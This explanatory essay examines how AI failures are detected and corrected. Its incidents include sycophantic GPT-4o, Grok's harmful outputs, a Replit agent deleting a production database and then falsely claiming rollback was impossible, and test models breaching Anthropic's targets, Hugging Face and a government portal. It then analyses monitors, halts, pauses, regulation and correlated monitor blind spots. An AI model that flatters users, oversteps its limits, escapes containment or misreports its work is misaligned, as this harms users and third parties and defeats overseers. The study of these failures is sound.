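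OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on a Friday. By Sunday, its staff saw that the model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the update.

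The two Grok cases show that the same company can respond at very different speeds. In July 2025 xAI disabled the chatbot's public replies on the social network X within a day of the first antisemitic posts. The following winter, users had Grok edit photographs to undress real people. Complaints came early because the images were public, so the company had all the information it needed to act quickly. But X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, and announced a block on such edits several days later. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute.

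Only the Replit deletion probably happened too quickly for anyone to interrupt. The agent wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). It also wrongly told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible (AI Incident Database, *SaaStr*). Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to the blogger Vanlightly. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the data.

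For months, no one noticed that Anthropic's models had breached other organisations during testing. Anthropic later searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found breaches of three organisations. Six runs were responsible, four of them against the same organisation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*. That is about one run in 23,500. The earliest breach dated from April, PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations detected the activity at the time, according to GovTech.

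The models were told to break into a fictional system, but an outside testing company had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* describes one run in which the model concluded that its target was real and stopped its attack, the clearest case of self-limitation in the table. But in four other runs, a model entered a real company's database. Meta reported a similar breach in August 2026, also after an outside tester's mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

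Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, stopped an attack by OpenAI's models about six days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day but did not realise until 20 July that its own models were the cause. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

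The attack was slow enough for people to follow. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Signs of trouble had also appeared weeks earlier, according to the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attackers downloaded four private code repositories, and halting a model does not retrieve files it has already copied.

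Most of these faults look consistent, but the table can't show how common each kind is. A fault that affects millions of users in the same way makes news, whereas an agent that ruins one person's files usually doesn't. The Replit label is also uncertain. The agent broke explicit instructions for no evident purpose, which suggests incoherence, but showing that a model's errors vary takes repeated attempts at the same task.

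### Noticing, deciding and halting

OpenAI's Control Room is the fastest corrector that any of these companies has described. It connects to every job in which OpenAI's researchers run a model, and it stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI describes the system in *Control Room* and its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

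The halt takes place on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports this in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) and adds that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Noticing a problem and deciding to act take much longer than the halt itself. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If every step took its full time, the halt would account for about 1% of the delay. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 160 actions in the hour before the halt and one or two more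 during it.

The incident of 20 September tested this arrangement. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI noticed the problem much faster than in July, when it had taken more than a week. Most of the delay in September came between noticing the problem and stopping the run.

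OpenAI could shorten the lag further by letting the monitor halt a job without human approval. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI already plans to do this for jobs in which a model reaches the internet. But false alarms would interrupt harmless jobs. If a monitor checked 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would halt about 100 harmless jobs a day. A laboratory can restart an experiment, but a hospital that used AI to schedule operations might prefer to have a person check first.

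Control Room covers research, so it would not have stopped a customer's agent like the one that deleted Lemkin's database. A halt also stops only the model. If the agent has already started a program that deletes files, that program may keep running.

### Company pauses

A company can also stop a whole class of work while it looks for the fault. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it checked each kind of work before resuming it. It also stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued.

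The September escape led to a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, which covered training and testing of the most capable models. OpenAI used the time to add two independent layers of blocking. CRN reports that Anthropic likewise stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began investigating. These pauses prevented further incidents of the same kind while staff investigated, which a 35-second halt of one job can't do.

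But a pause depends on whether the company will accept the expense and delay, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new security work has been expensive and has delayed its research. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that this promise is voluntary, although European law requires leading developers to have some policy of this kind. In August OpenAI judged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest risk level in cybersecurity. It halted much of the work on the model but allowed some training and testing that met its new security rules.

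### Deadlines, regulators and new laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois has also passed a 72-hour rule and a requirement for a yearly outside audit, according to CPO Magazine.

Reporting deadlines in New York and California are counted only from when the developer knows or has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so they can't shorten the time it takes to notice one. Anthropic took about three months to find the April breaches. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it in September.

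California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. A deleted database would not qualify, so the reporting system would miss many of the incoherent failures most likely in ordinary use.

The European Union's powers go further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been slow to use these powers. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, nearly five months after the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such testing. An investigation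 that opens months later can't limit the original damage, but the prospect of a fine may make companies more careful.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the U.S. homeland security secretary order a model's shutdown after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web (2026). CPO Magazine reports that it would impose fines of up to $20 million a day for failing to shut down a rogue system.

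Regulators and outside experts also depend on what companies let them see. OpenAI did not give members of Congress the logs they asked for, The Next Web reports. It invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's internal services had become unstable on 4 July, and staff began treating this as a security incident the next day, 日本時事新聞 reports. The review's scope therefore excluded the days when OpenAI might have prevented the breach.

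Slow institutions also fall behind because the systems they regulate keep changing. METR tracks this change with a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

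| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 2% |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 10% |
| EU duties taking effect to EU powers of enforcement | 1 year | About 10-fold |
| Signing of the RAISE Act to its taking effect | Just over 1 year | About 11-fold |

AI can change a lot in the time it takes to bring a law into force, though it changes little within a reporting deadline. If legislators write rules for the failures they know about, agents may be doing tasks ten times as long by the time those rules apply. A general duty, such as being able to shut a system down, is likely to stay useful for longer than a list of forbidden behaviours.

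Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI does in practice. He took the length of task that models complete 80% of the time and compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

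Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat the growth column as a forecast for offices and hospitals. It is less reassuring about accidents, because an agent can do damage without completing a long task. The longer people let agents work unattended, the longer a failure can continue before anyone looks, and Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent as the models took more actions.

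### Faults that nobody had listed

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it, but none of the tests that could have blocked the release measured flattery. The automatic test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and their vague impression was a better sign of the new fault than measurements designed for old ones. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

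A model that OpenAI had trained to work for long periods also failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, during limited use inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The immune system has a similar weakness against new viruses, and it keeps a memory of them for later infections, much as OpenAI's new tests preserve a record of the failures.

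Some monitors work without anyone specifying the kind of fault in advance. For example, an alarm can go off when a model reaches the internet from a sealed environment, whatever the cause. Such an alarm can catch an incoherent failure that no one imagined, as long as the failure has an effect that someone has forbidden. It would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because the model was only talking to people, as OpenAI had released it to do.

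Several responses can also begin before anyone has diagnosed the failure. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o before it fully understood what had gone wrong with the new one. After the Replit deletion, Replit improved its rollback and separated developers' experimental databases from the ones customers use, according to SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025). That separation protects customers' data from an agent working on an experimental copy, whether the agent is confused or following bad instructions.

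A rate limit gives slower correctors time to act. If people take an hour to stop an agent that deletes one file a second, they lose 3,600 files, but with a limit of 50 deletions an hour they lose only 50. The limit would also slow an agent that had a good reason to delete thousands of files, so companies will be tempted to raise it.

Rollback works only if an earlier version was sound and someone kept it. It suits sudden faults like the April update, but if every version shares a weakness, there is no safe version to return to. Replacing a model that many people are using also takes time. OpenAI's change to the standing instructions took effect within hours and reduced the harm while the full rollback was under way.

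### Do AI monitors share the models' blind spots?

People can't review everything that AI agents do, so developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. OpenAI first uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon.

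If the watching model often makes the same mistakes as the model it watches, its check adds little. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

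Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Neither study tested whether a monitor overlooks a destructive agent, so we can't use their figures to estimate how many failures a monitor would miss. But both studies undermine the assumption that two AI checks are independent.

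Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of failures. If the second monitor misses 60% of the failures that the first one missed, both miss 6%, so adding the second monitor reduces undetected failures by 40% instead of 90%.

When a fresh copy of the same model checks an agent's work, shared blind spots are probably less of a problem for incoherent failures, because the copy is unlikely to repeat an error that varies from one attempt to the next. A consistent fault is more likely to affect both.

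Developers can reduce the overlap by mixing different kinds of monitor. Detectors that inspect internal activity may catch problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning, and a simple rule about network access has none of a language model's tendencies. The corrector that ended the July 2026 breach belonged to a different organisation, which had its own systems to protect and saw the attack from the defender's side.

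### Models that no developer can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o because it ran on computers the company controlled. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. If such a model proves faulty, the developer can release a corrected version but can't delete the copies people already have. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, Meta asked websites to remove it, but copies kept circulating.

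Nobody can halt all these copies centrally, and they may be running unmonitored. A legal order to shut down a model would therefore have little effect once thousands of people have it. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safety training. The remaining correctors are the ones that surround any AI system, such as backups, spending caps, spam filters, bank checks and the companies that rent out computing power.

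Open-weight models have some protection against sudden faults, because a downloaded copy doesn't change unless its owner changes it. The flawed GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached every user within two days, which couldn't happen with downloaded copies. Open-weight models can also help correctors, because defenders who have their own copy don't need another company's permission to use it. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems with the help of an open-weight model from China, according to Tom's Hardware.

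### AI as a corrector

AI also speeds up correction, and the strongest evidence for this comes from work on software flaws. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' AI systems searched large programs for flaws the organisers had planted. They found 54 of them, patched 43 and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws the organisers had not planted.

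Similar work is under way outside contests. After the Hugging Face breach, a software supplier published an update listing eight vulnerabilities and credited OpenAI with finding them, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI also has its strongest models constantly try to break out of its research environments, so that staff can close gaps before they lead to a real failure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI offers more powerful cybersecurity tools to vetted defenders than to the public. This may give defenders a head start.

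A security fix protects users only after they install it, no matter how quickly the flaw was found. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its AI agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to public software projects in six months, with people reviewing every fix before submission. This review guards against bad patches but limits how much sooner AI can get fixes to users, while an attacker who uses AI to find the same flaw doesn't have to wait for a review.

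AI can also help people notice failures. Anthropic searched its 141,006 test runs and published the results within a week of starting, which would have been nearly impossible by hand. But the search missed a breach from January, and it began only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, although the records of the April breaches had been available for months.

Faults in AI models are harder to repair than faults in ordinary software, which a programmer can often fix by changing a few lines. A bad tendency in a model may be spread across billions of numbers that no one can edit with confidence. After the September escape, OpenAI ended training of the model involved and planned to start again with a new one instead of trying to repair the old one.
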